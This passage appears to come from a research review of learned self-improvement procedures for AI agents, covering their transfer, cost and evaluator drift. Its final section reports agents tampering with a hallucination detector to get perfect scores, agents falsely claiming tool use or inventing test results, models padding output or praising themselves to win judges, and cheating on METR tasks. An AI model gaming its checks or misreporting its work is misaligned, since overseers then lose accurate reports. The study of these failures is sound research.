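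Even so, Goldie and colleagues found that tuning on more tasks helped in held-out fields. Random tasks can come from any of the training fields, so a larger sample probably covered more fields too. The experiment therefore supports tuning on more varied tasks, but it doesn't show whether extra tasks within a field would have been enough to produce the gain. The agents' algorithms also often did worse on hidden datasets than on the ones used to develop them, so a gain can fail to transfer even within one field.

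### From memorising tasks to learning them

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of training tasks. They made each task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the images with a random linear transformation and shuffling the ten labels. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was given a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to predict the label of the next one. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it could learn a new task only from the examples in its context.

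When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them. It did well on a familiar task from the first image and didn't improve with more examples. When trained on more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it had been given, so it improved on familiar tasks but not on new ones. General learning appeared only in large networks trained on at least 8,192 tasks. These networks improved with examples even on new tasks made from pictures of clothing.

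Meta-TTL's earlier meta-prompt, with its stored facts about three games and its rule to identify the game first, closely resembles the middle stage.

The table gives the network's accuracy on different kinds of image after training on digits alone. It saw 99 examples of each task and predicted the label of the 100th. The comparison is a network trained by ordinary gradient descent, with an update after each example:

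| Images | Learned procedure | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers in photographs | 14.6% | 10.2% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The learned procedure outperforms gradient descent on all five sets, so it transfers in that sense, but it is too inaccurate to be useful on the two sets of photographs.

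Kirsch and colleagues raised accuracy on the images of animals and vehicles to about 45% by first passing them through a network trained on other photographs. The procedure was still learned from digits, but the second network supplied knowledge of what photographs contain. A language agent's base model may similarly supply knowledge of a domain that the improvement procedure was not trained on.

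Kirsch and colleagues also found that, across several types of network, the size of a network's working memory predicted its ability to learn new tasks much better than its number of weights. A network has to keep everything it has learned about a task in that memory, since its weights don't change. The same could be true of language agents, whose procedures often pass on only a few notes or a rewritten prompt, but these experiments didn't test it.

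More tasks also made training harder. The network often made almost no progress for a long period, and this period grew with the number of tasks. Larger batches shortened this period. Using the same label order in a fraction of each batch removed it, apparently because the network could memorise something simple before it learned to learn.

The threshold of 8,192 tasks doesn't apply directly to language agents. Kirsch and colleagues trained their network from scratch, while a language agent's base model can already learn from examples in its context. The outer loop only has to adjust this existing ability, which may take far fewer tasks.

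### VeLO, a learned optimiser

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) applied broad training to optimisers. Like Andrychowicz and colleagues, they replaced gradient descent's hand-written update rule with a neural network. One network processes each block of weights in the model being trained and generates the parameters of a much smaller network, which calculates the change to each weight.

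VeLO's meta-training covered image classifiers, autoencoders, recurrent networks and Transformers of various sizes, and took about 4,000 months of computing on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. On half of the tasks in Metz and colleagues' test suite, VeLO trained models at least four times as fast as the standard optimiser Adam with a tuned learning rate. On 14% of the tasks, it was more than 16 times as fast.

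Metz and colleagues found that VeLO performed much worse outside the range of its training, on much larger models, much longer training runs and reinforcement learning. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO must also be given the total number of training steps in advance, because it uses this number to estimate how much of the run remains. The paper tested VeLO on a separate benchmark from the industry group MLCommons and found it no faster than competing optimisers at reducing the training error.

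VeLO's history shows that a learned procedure's lead on its original test suite can disappear on a suite chosen by other researchers. The same could happen with language agents, because the researchers who write the procedure usually also choose the test.

### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an update rule turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. People normally write this rule as equations, but *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study published in Nature in which the rule was learned instead.

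Their agents choose actions and also make predictions that have no preset meaning. The learning rule is a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes the predictions and rewards as input and determines how to update the agent. Its weights are random at first, so the agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents then learn under this one rule, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. The researchers then freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from scratch.

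Researchers trained the first version of the learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari video games. They tested it without further changes on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added these two benchmarks to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games not used to train either version. The discovered rules matched or beat leading human-designed methods on a number of benchmarks, even when the observations and actions were very different from those in training. They also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in training.

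Performance rose with the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and with the amount of experience. Moving from 57 to 103 environments changed all of these to some extent, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of variety. Disco103 was trained on both Atari and ProcGen, so its results on them don't test transfer, and the three unseen games are a better test.

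Independent tests show a more uneven picture. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used Disco103 to train small networks that read short lists of numbers instead of images. On the Atari games, the agents saw the 128 bytes of the console's memory. Gaspard compared it with DQN, a human-designed method from 2015, and also trained a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 games defined by random neural networks. The table gives average scores over five agents, and higher is better throughout:

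| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games. Four of the six were in its training set, including Breakout, where it still did barely better than an untrained rule. The observations took a different form than in training, and the agents were a different size.

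This was a demanding test for Disco103. The agents trained for 4 million decisions, far fewer than in the original study. They also chose their actions partly at random during testing, while DQN always took the action it rated highest. The results show that a rule can fail under a new set-up even on a familiar task, but they don't show which part of the set-up caused the failure.

GREMLIN shows a clearer effect of distance from the training games. On four new games from the same random generator, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six games designed by people, it closed an average of 43% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, and its results varied widely. Three agents scored between 271 and 284 on Space Invaders, while the other two scored 19 and 34. Gaspard ran the discovery process only once, with less than 1% of the experience used for Disco57, so more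 training might have narrowed the difference.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103 also behaves differently when other agents are learning at the same time, whereas MAPPO, a standard method for groups of agents, does not. Tuning the learning rate and the amount of exploration made little difference to Disco103's scores, so the researchers conclude that the behaviour comes from the rule itself. They tried only three values of each setting, though, so other adjustments might still help.

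### The case against fixed procedures

Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed procedures fail when the domain changes or the agent's abilities grow. They illustrate the first problem with STaR (2022), which trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to a correct answer. In a domain without known answers, a person has to design another source of feedback. STaR would also be a poor way to learn fine motor skills.

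A procedure can also stop helping as the agent improves, even if the domain stays the same. Many agents check their own work. If such an agent gets better at producing answers but not at judging them, it has more trouble telling which new answers are improvements. The procedure that helped at the start then selects almost at random. Liu and van der Schaar cite evidence of this pattern in earlier self-improvement loops.

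Some researchers would prefer agents to evaluate and revise their own ways of learning. They define whether an agent controls its learning by who makes the decisions during learning rather than who designed the agent, since people wrote the first version of every agent. They expect this process of evaluation and revision to transfer well across domains, because questions such as whether progress has stalled apply equally to reasoning and navigation. The agent still needs a way to measure progress in each domain.

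Gradient descent is an obvious counterexample to the claim that fixed procedures don't generalise, because it has remained useful across many domains and as models have grown enormously. But people still have to choose the error measure and step size for each new problem. Liu and van der Schaar could reply that they want agents to take over exactly this work.

A learned but frozen procedure only partly meets their objection. The outer loop can replace a designer's assumptions with rules that worked across many tasks, and those rules can vary with circumstances. For example, Meta-TTL's instructions treat a failure differently depending on whether the agent followed the advice. But the rules stay the same, so a frozen procedure may lack a response that a new domain needs if meta-training never rewarded it.

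*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) shows that a rule with frozen weights can still adapt through its memory. The rule, Disco103, has a memory that changes as an agent learns. Luo used it to train agents to play Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, and multiplied all the rewards by a constant. The rule performed well with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset its memory to zero after every update.

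Old memories can also do harm. Luo took the internal state from an agent trained with very large rewards and gave it to a new agent with very small ones. The new agent scored 0.53 out of 1 when it could revise this state as it learned, but 0.02 when Luo restored the old state after every update. When the reward sizes matched, the scores were 0.90 and 0.93, so a fixed memory was harmful only when it came from a different setting. For language agents, this suggests that whether a prompt contains facts from an old domain may matter less than whether the agent can overwrite them.

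A rule can seem more adaptable than it is because of other differences between the agents being compared. When Luo reversed the controls midway through training, agents using Disco103 at first seemed to recover much better than agents using DQN, but the two methods stored different amounts of past experience. With equal storage, DQN recovered slightly better, and clearing its old experience at the reversal increased its lead. Comparisons between language agents could have the same problem if one agent keeps more of its history.

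The language-agent experiments provide even less evidence about what happens as an agent's abilities grow. Lou and colleagues moved their instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, but the argument is about agents that become stronger. Hu and colleagues' agent designs changed rank when they were moved to better models, which suggests that the concern is reasonable. To test this concern, researchers could learn one procedure with a weak model and another with a strong one, then compare both on the strong model.

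Continuing to revise the procedure isn't necessarily safer than freezing it. MetaSkill-Evolve lost its gain on OfficeQA after one more iteration and revision, while the frozen meta agents from *Hyperagents* did well throughout 50 iterations on mathematics grading. Over short periods, a bad revision may be riskier than an outdated procedure.

### Conditions for transfer

These results suggest seven conditions. The table marks each as shown, suggested or untested for language agents, unless it names another kind of system:

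| Condition | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared structure | Shown | The no-free-lunch theorem requires it, but doesn't identify the structure that matters |
| Diverse training tasks | Shown for small networks, suggested for language agents | Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks directly, and Goldie and colleagues did so for prompts |
| No stored task facts | Suggested | Deleting facts from Meta-TTL's prompt helped on three new games |
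| Usable feedback in the new domain | Untested | The language-agent transfer tests all supplied it |
| A compatible interface | Suggested | Disco103 did poorly on Breakout with a new form of input |
| A similar base model | Suggested | Some agent designs lost their advantage with another model, but Meta-TTL's prompt survived one change |
| Enough attempts | Suggested | Meta-TTL's lead on text adventures grew over the session |

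The conditions vary with the kind of procedure. A similar base model can be enough for a written procedure, but not for one trained into the base model's weights.

Text also makes it easier to connect an agent to a new task. Kirsch and colleagues' network can't readily handle inputs and outputs of arbitrary size, whereas a language agent can read a description of almost any task. Small mismatches in format can still greatly reduce performance, as happened when the initial hyperagents formatted their replies badly. A procedure that checks the format first would be useful in many domains, even if it contained no deeper insight into learning.

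Whether a procedure that eventually works is worth using depends on how many attempts it needs. GREMLIN's agents almost never reached the goal in Acrobot after 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned to by 4 million. DQN had nearly reached its final score by 500,000 steps. Language agents usually get far fewer attempts, and learning between attempts uses more tokens. A Meta-TTL session of six attempts at a text adventure used 364,000 tokens, compared with 196,000 for an agent that never changed its prompt.

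Feedback is the most important gap because new domains often lack it. Researchers could repeat Meta-TTL's telecom test with only the customer's messages as feedback and compare the learned instructions with generic ones. If the learned instructions still performed better, they would probably be useful at a real help desk.

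## How much design work is still done by people?

Learning an improvement procedure is partly meant to save people work. Zhang and colleagues describe their hyperagents as handling paper review and robotics "without manual, domain-specific engineering". This is fair of the agents' code, which nobody wrote for either domain, but people still designed other parts of the experiment. The researchers drew 300 papers from a dataset and divided them equally among training, validation and test sets. They gave paper review a validation set because agents that imitate human judgements tend to overfit, and they gave robotics none. They chose GPT-4o to judge the papers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to write the reward functions. They picked torso height as the robotics test because a reward for walking doesn't make the robot jump.

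Systems differ a lot in how much they leave to people. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them partly by how far people remain in the loop, because labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, let a language model rewrite the strategy of an evolutionary search while the search is running. The table lists what people set in EvoX and in two systems from earlier sections:

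| Part | Meta-TTL | Hyperagents | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A generic instruction to study the last attempt | A small program with two tools and a one-sentence prompt | Random choice among earlier solutions |
| What can change | The meta agent's instructions | All the code of both agents | The solutions and the search strategy |
| Tasks | Three benchmarks, split by hand | Four domains, with fixed splits | 196 optimisation problems |
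| Evaluator | Benchmark scores, combined into W-AUC | Accuracy, tests or a simulator | A scorer for each problem and a formula for strategies |
| Selection rule | Keep new instructions if their normalised score is higher | Choose parents by a fixed formula | Replace the strategy when progress stalls |
| Budget | Three or six attempts per session | Usually 100 iterations | Usually 100 iterations |
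| Base model | Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet for most edits, various models for tasks | GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro |

The systems differ most in the second row. In all three, people choose the tasks, the evaluator and the base model. In *RSIFlow* (2026), the task agent's weights can also change from round to round, but the meta agent keeps the same base model and changes only its actions, skills and planning.

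### A designer for the designer

An outer loop needs its own starting point, scoring rule and budget, and so does any loop above it. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding another loop only moves the design problem up a level.

In practice, this regress soon takes too many tokens to continue. A 100-iteration hyperagent run uses about 84 million tokens. Comparing 20 improvement procedures, with one 100-iteration run each, would take about 1.7 billion tokens. Comparing 20 ways of searching for procedures, each of which tries 20 procedures, would take over 33 billion.

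Self-reference replaces the stack of levels with one program that edits itself. *Gödel Agent* (2024) contrasts agents whose learning algorithm updates only their policy with agents whose learning algorithm also updates itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a single kind of proof collapses all the higher levels into one, because a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile must already account for its effect on later rewrites.

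Written instructions can also be used to improve themselves. In *Skill$^{\infty}$*, an agent follows a meta-skill to improve ordinary skills, then to improve the meta-skill itself. This avoids the need for a second procedure, but someone still has to supply a second set of tasks, each with a starting skill, test problems and a search budget. Wang and colleagues' pipeline also revises itself, but they set the number of steps at five and decided how often the slow loop would run.

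A process outside the program must still run each new version, score it and decide which version makes the next change. Even if an agent could rewrite the rules for these steps, the new rules would run on hardware it didn't design. Zhang and colleagues accept that every real system limits what the agent can change, and they aim to let it change more.

How much a fixed part matters depends on what it rules out. The Python interpreter stays fixed in hyperagents, but it can run any computable program, so it hardly limits the design. A poor rule for choosing parents could leave a promising line of agents with too few descendants to develop. The evaluator matters even more, though people have reasons to keep it fixed.

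### Meta$^n$: more levels from one fixed operation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) leave the improvement operation fixed on purpose. *Meta$^n$* starts from the observation that systems which edit themselves must leave part of their editing machinery alone to stay stable, which limits them to about two levels in practice. In Meta$^n$, the operation never changes, but it works on its own earlier products. If $\Omega$ is the operation and $x_n$ is the result after $n$ applications, then

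$$x_{n+1} = \Omega(x_n)$$

The system adds layers until the results converge, so nobody has to choose the number of layers in advance.

With two base models, Meta$^n$ did better than earlier self-improving agents on all eight families of benchmarks. It was also the only method to score above zero on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult grid puzzles, though solving one puzzle would have been enough for that.

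People also designed how lessons pass from one layer to the next. Before each call to generate or refine a candidate, Meta$^n$ shortens its history to fit a fixed budget, so a lesson from an early layer can help later only if it remains in the shortened history.

*What to Preserve in Recursive Computation* (2026) replaces this hand-made shortening step with a learned one, trained on records of earlier Meta$^n$ searches and then frozen. The experiment leaves the rest of the system unchanged, including the archive, the rules for choosing parents and accepting candidates, the prompt, and the evaluator. The researchers still had to design the training.

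The number of levels in a system is a poor measure of how much of it people designed. Meta$^n$ has many levels, but its operation is completely fixed. Hyperagents have two parts in one program, and their procedure is editable.

### EvoX: changing the search strategy during the search

An evolutionary search keeps a collection of solutions and prompts a language model to produce new ones from them. In EvoX, the strategy determines which earlier solution to modify, which others to show the model as inspiration, and whether to request a small refinement, a structural redesign or a change of any kind. Every run starts by choosing solutions at random.

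EvoX checks its progress after each window of $W$ iterations, usually a tenth of the budget. If $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best scores before and after the window, the strategy's own score is

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}$$

If the gain falls below a threshold, a language model writes a new strategy based on earlier strategies, their scores, and a summary of the current solutions. The new strategy replaces the current one if its code passes a validity check, and the solutions found so far stay in the collection.

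The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting score, which are usually harder to achieve. With a window of ten, a strategy earns about 0.013 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and about 0.015 for a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues chose this weighting. As with any branch result, a strategy can also score well because it took over at a good moment. EvoX partly allows for this by storing a description of the collection with each strategy's score.

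In one run, EvoX searched for a program that filters noise from a changing signal. Random choice stalled, and at iteration 20 EvoX switched to refining the single best program, which also failed. At iteration 40, it began combining programs with different strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter and a fast one. This produced the run's largest gain, 0.119. EvoX later used a standard method, the upper confidence bound, to favour programs it had rarely modified, and finished with small refinements. Its final score was 34.1% higher than the score of a search that chose at random throughout.

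Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with three other open systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) on 14 problems in mathematics and computer systems, with three runs per base model. In their reported scores, EvoX had the best average or tied for it on 11 problems with GPT-5 and on 12 with Gemini 3.0 Pro. On 172 programming problems, its median score was 75.5 out of 100, against 56.2 for the best of the others. The set of problems is broad, but the systems differ in more than whether the strategy can change, so the results don't show how much of EvoX's advantage comes from that difference.

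Liu and colleagues ran a better test of the changing strategy on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the aim is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. They started EvoX from four standard strategies, and each time it did better than the same strategy left fixed. The benefit probably varies by problem, though, since Gemini 3.0 Pro made substantial progress on a data-transfer problem with random choice alone.

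EvoX starts over from random choice on every new problem, so these results measure adaptation within a search, not whether a strategy learned on one problem would help on the next.

### Letting hyperagents choose their own parents

Hyperagents normally choose parents by a fixed rule whose formula uses numbers picked by people. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when the agents could rewrite the rule, and 0.532 with the original hand-made rule.

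The agents' rules recovered about 60% of the hand-made rule's measured advantage over random choice, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Because the experiment doesn't establish that the hand-made rule is better than random choice, it can't show how well the agents replaced it.

Zhang and colleagues see early signs in these rules that the system can rediscover and adapt search strategies people have already proposed. EvoX similarly rediscovered greedy search and upper confidence bounds. Rediscovering a known method can save someone the work of choosing it, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such systems can reliably find better methods than people have.

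### A faster start or a higher ceiling

A learned procedure can help an agent reach a given score sooner, or it can help it reach a score that it would otherwise never reach. A single measurement can't tell these apart. Suppose an agent's score after $k$ iterations is

$$S(k) = C\,(1 - e^{-k/\tau})$$

where $C$ is its ceiling and a smaller $\tau$ means faster progress. An agent with a ceiling of 0.63 and $\tau = 10$ scores about 0.63 after 50 iterations. So does an agent with a ceiling of 0.90 and $\tau = 42$. After 200 iterations, the first still scores 0.63, and the second scores 0.89.

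Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, this time letting them keep editing their meta agents. The median score was 0.640 (0.550–0.720) for agents that came from the earlier runs on paper review and robotics, and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for agents that started afresh. The difference is three of the 100 test tasks and isn't statistically significant.

Transferred agents reached 0.630 in the 50-iteration test with frozen meta agents. Running four times as many iterations, with editing allowed, raised the median by only 0.01. The fresh agents nearly caught up, so they apparently built adequate tools of their own. This pattern is consistent with transfer giving agents a faster start but about the same maximum score.

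A single transfer from a first pair of domains to a third is therefore weak evidence that improvements accumulate. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recursive gains, requiring that successive revisions, each inherited from the last, improve later adaptation. One transfer can't meet that standard, but a chain of several domains could if researchers compared each new meta agent with its predecessor on the next domain.

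*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) provides some evidence that revising the improver raises the ceiling on total gains. It compares an original improver with a revised one on the same system and under the same budget, over five rounds called terms. In the second term, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. By the fifth, the gains had fallen to 1.4 and 0.7, and the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. If the gains keep shrinking at the same rate, the totals will level off at about 28 and 21.5, so the gap won't close. But this is an extrapolation from one system, and both improvers had almost stopped making gains.

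EvoX shows a similar pattern on the Heilbronn problem with GPT-5. Early on, EvoX and GEPA both passed a score of 0.031 for less than a dollar in model costs. GEPA then stalled at 0.0323 after about 20 iterations, while EvoX reached 0.0339, still below the best human result of 0.0360.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system for 200 iterations from a strong starting design, which combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, the grader designed by people. The best grader from this run scored 0.700 on the 100 test tasks, compared with 0.670 for ProofAutoGrader. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The full benchmark includes the tasks used for training and validation, so some of that gain may come from fitting them.

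The average size of the error barely changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175. Since the new grader gave fewer wrong grades, the average error among the wrong grades must have risen, from about 0.41 to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues report no run that pairs ProofAutoGrader with the initial meta agent, so it isn't clear how much the transferred meta agent contributed.

### When does meta-training pay for itself?

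Meta-training is worth its cost if it saves enough work on later tasks. If $M$ is the cost of meta-training, $T$ is the cost of adapting to a new domain with the learned procedure, and $F$ is the cost of reaching the same score without it, the number of new domains needed to recover the cost is

$$N = \frac{M}{F - T}$$

For hyperagents, $M$ is about 84 million tokens. On mathematics grading, an iteration costs about 0.44 million tokens, so the 50 iterations after transfer cost 22 million. The value of $F$ depends on how soon a fresh run would reach a similar score:

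| Iterations a fresh run needs | Cost of fresh run (million tokens) | Saving per domain (million tokens) | Domains needed to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88 | 66 | 2 |
| 100 | 44 | 22 | 4 |
| 60 | 26 | 4 | 19 |
| 50 or fewer | 22 or less | None | Never |

The first row applies if the fresh agents needed all 200 iterations to reach about 0.61. If they got there sooner, the other rows apply. The sum also depends on the procedure transferring equally well to every later domain, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one.

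A person could tune the agent instead. Suppose tokens cost 5 dollars per million and a person's time costs 100 dollars an hour. Meta-training then costs about 420 dollars, and adapting to each new domain costs another 110. If a person can produce an equally good agent in one hour per domain, the learned procedure never pays for itself. If the person needs two hours, it pays for itself after five domains, and if they need eight, after one.

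These prices are only assumptions, but the experiments give some idea of the human effort. ProofAutoGrader consists mainly of a page or so of instructions, yet it scored higher than the transferred agents' median. Customising the prompt for the Darwin Gödel Machine also took modest effort. People replaced the sections on a particular software issue, its patch and its tests with places for the task agent's code, a description of the task and a results report. The prompt mentions neither papers nor robots, yet that system's scores didn't differ significantly from those of hyperagents. Writing such a prompt could plausibly take an hour or two, plus the time to find out that it was needed.

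Meta-TTL is cheaper. Its training costs 30 to 70 dollars per benchmark, which is less than an hour of a person's time at the assumed rate. It could repay that cost quickly if its instructions beat those a person would write in an hour, but Lou and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

Both sums leave out the cost of building the system and preparing its data. For mathematics grading, hyperagents used 200 expert-graded solutions for training and validation. Each new domain would need its own examples, though someone tuning an agent by hand might need fewer.

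A third option is to leave the agent unchanged and use the tokens for more attempts or longer reasoning. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic changes to an agent's surrounding code didn't consistently beat this approach when both had the same feedback and computation. The changes also generalised poorly to held-out tasks. For a domain with only a few tasks, extra attempts may therefore require the fewest resources, since they need neither meta-training nor a redesigned agent.

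## What goes wrong when the optimiser shapes the criteria it is judged by?

In Meta-TTL, EvoX and the main hyperagent experiments, people chose the evaluator and the agents couldn't edit it. This is harder when no test for the work exists. For example, an agent that writes research papers needs a judge, and the judge may have to change as the papers do. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every loop in which agents revise their own skills assumes that a reliable metric already exists. If one process both improves the agent and adjusts the metric, scores can rise because the agent got better or because the metric became easier to satisfy.

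### Exploited, stale and drifting evaluators

Suppose an agent writes reports and a language model scores them. The model rewards clear arguments, but it also scores longer reports slightly higher. If the agent discovers this and pads its reports, it is exploiting a fixed but imperfect evaluator.

A judge that starts out accurate can also become inaccurate without changing, because the reports it scores change. For example, it might be able to tell good reports from bad ones while the agent is a beginner, but not once the arguments become too technical for it to follow.

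Now suppose the researchers retrain the judge on reports it has already accepted. Some of these are padded, so the new judge rewards length more than the old one did. Only this case is self-caused evaluator drift, because the process under evaluation has changed its own evaluator. Exploitation and staleness contribute to the drift by adding misjudged reports to the next judge's training data.

One can tell a drifted judge from an exploited or stale one by scoring an old report again, because only a drifted judge could give it a score that differs from the original by more than chance variation.

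### A worked model of drift

Let the evaluator's score be

$$s = q + w x$$

where $q$ is the quality of a report, $x$ is an irrelevant feature such as length, and $w$ is the weight that the evaluator mistakenly puts on it. In each round the agent has one unit of effort, which can add 0.10 to quality or 0.30 to the feature. It spends the unit wherever the score rises most.

Effort on quality raises the score by 0.10, and effort on the feature raises it by $0.30w$. These are equal when $w$ is one third. Below that value, the flaw in the evaluator doesn't misdirect the agent. With $w = 0.10$, padding would add only 0.03 to the score, so the agent keeps improving quality.

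Suppose the evaluator is then refitted after each round on the reports it accepted. Reports vary by chance, and because the feature is easier to change, it varies more. Let the standard deviation be 0.10 for quality and 0.30 for the feature. If the two vary independently and follow a normal distribution, selection by score leaves the accepted reports above average on both, in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{excess in } x}{\text{excess in } q} = w \cdot \frac{0.30^2}{0.10^2} = 9w$$

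An evaluator that scores new reports by their resemblance to accepted ones would take $9w$ as its new weight. Even if it moves only an eighth of the way there, the new weight is $w + (9w - w)/8 = 2w$, so the weight doubles at every refit:

| Round | Weight $w$ | Effort goes to | Quality | Feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.10 | Quality | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
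| 2 | 0.20 | Quality | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.40 | Feature | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.80 | Feature | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.34 |

Quality stops improving after round 2, but the score keeps rising, and faster than before, so someone watching only the score would think progress had sped up. In round 4, extra padding accounts for 0.24 of the gain. The remaining 0.20 comes from the higher weight on padding that was already there, so the score would have risen from 0.90 to 1.10 even if the agent had done nothing that round. If the original evaluator had been kept, quality would have reached 0.90.

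The model can also produce exploitation and staleness. If $w$ is fixed at 0.40, the agent pads from the first round. If $w$ is fixed at 0.10 but the evaluator can't distinguish levels of quality above 0.70, work on quality earns nothing after round 2. Padding still earns 0.03, so the agent switches to it.

The drift depends on how the evaluator is refitted. A regression on both accepted and rejected reports, which accounts for the feature's greater variation, would recover the old weight. But it couldn't correct that weight, because past verdicts contain no measure of quality except the evaluator's own.

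### Exploiting a fixed evaluator

Sakana AI's article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how researchers asked the system, which the company helped build, to fix one of its own faults. Its agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't, and in some cases later treated an invented test result as real. The researchers wrote a function to detect these false claims and told the system to improve its score on that function. Many of the resulting agents addressed the fault. Others scored well by interfering with the detection, which the instructions forbade, and one of these got a perfect score. The researchers found this by reviewing the record of code changes.

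This is a case of exploitation, because the scoring rule stayed as people had written it and no later evaluator learned from the false successes. It still comes close to an optimiser shaping its own criteria, since the agents changed what the evaluator could detect.

Easily produced features like the one in the worked model also turn up in training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how an environment would respond to an agent, with another model judging its predictions. The first model learned to add praise of its own output, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that training against a judge reduced the share of responses in the right script from 98.6% to 24.5% on tasks that called for English. When training also rewarded short hidden reasoning, the reasoning's average length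 fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can diverge from the truth. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made it favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, which was checked separately and not used in training, went from 21% to 20%. These are averages over three runs on 1,319 test problems.

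The accuracy was low because Zhou told the model to answer without reasoning first, and this matters for the size of the effect. If $a$ is accuracy, $F$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $M$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy is

$$(1-a)F - aM \le 1-a$$

At 20% accuracy, the gap can be as large as 80 points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. When the model could reason, its initial accuracy was 84%, which left fewer mistakes that could be scored as correct, and the gap was only 9 points.

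The model judged its own answers, and most of the rise in acceptance came from exploitation rather than from the judge becoming more lenient as it trained. The wrong answers had become more convincing even to judges that hadn't changed. When Zhou gave a sample of 128 problems to the untrained model, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. On the full test, acceptance by Gemma-3-12B, a model from another family that had taken no part in the training, rose from 76% to 92%. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, acceptance rose significantly in three runs out of five.

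Exploitation also makes an agent's capability hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. An outer loop also needs a rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating, and a procedure that encourages cheating could look more than 20 times as good under one rule as under another.

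### When agents outgrow the evaluator

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) argues that training against a frozen judge must eventually stall, because once the agent has learned every distinction the judge can make, all its answers get similar scores. The evaluator in the worked model has this limit, since it can't distinguish levels of quality above 0.70. The stall itself is harmless, but after it the agent can raise its score only through irrelevant features.

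A judge may also be used on kinds of output it was never validated on. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, extended the hyperagent approach to writing research papers, with a reviewer selected for agreement with real acceptance decisions. This reviewer accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a bias towards machine-written text, but no human reviewer read the generated papers, so the experiment can't rule out that some of them merited acceptance.

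Whether those papers are accepted depends heavily on the reviewer. Four automated reviewers accepted 5%, 40%, 86% and 31% of the papers from the best writing agent, and the 86% came from the reviewer that favoured machine-written papers. A search guided by that reviewer alone would have had little room to improve its acceptance rate. With only the strictest reviewer, there would have been almost no accepted papers to learn from.

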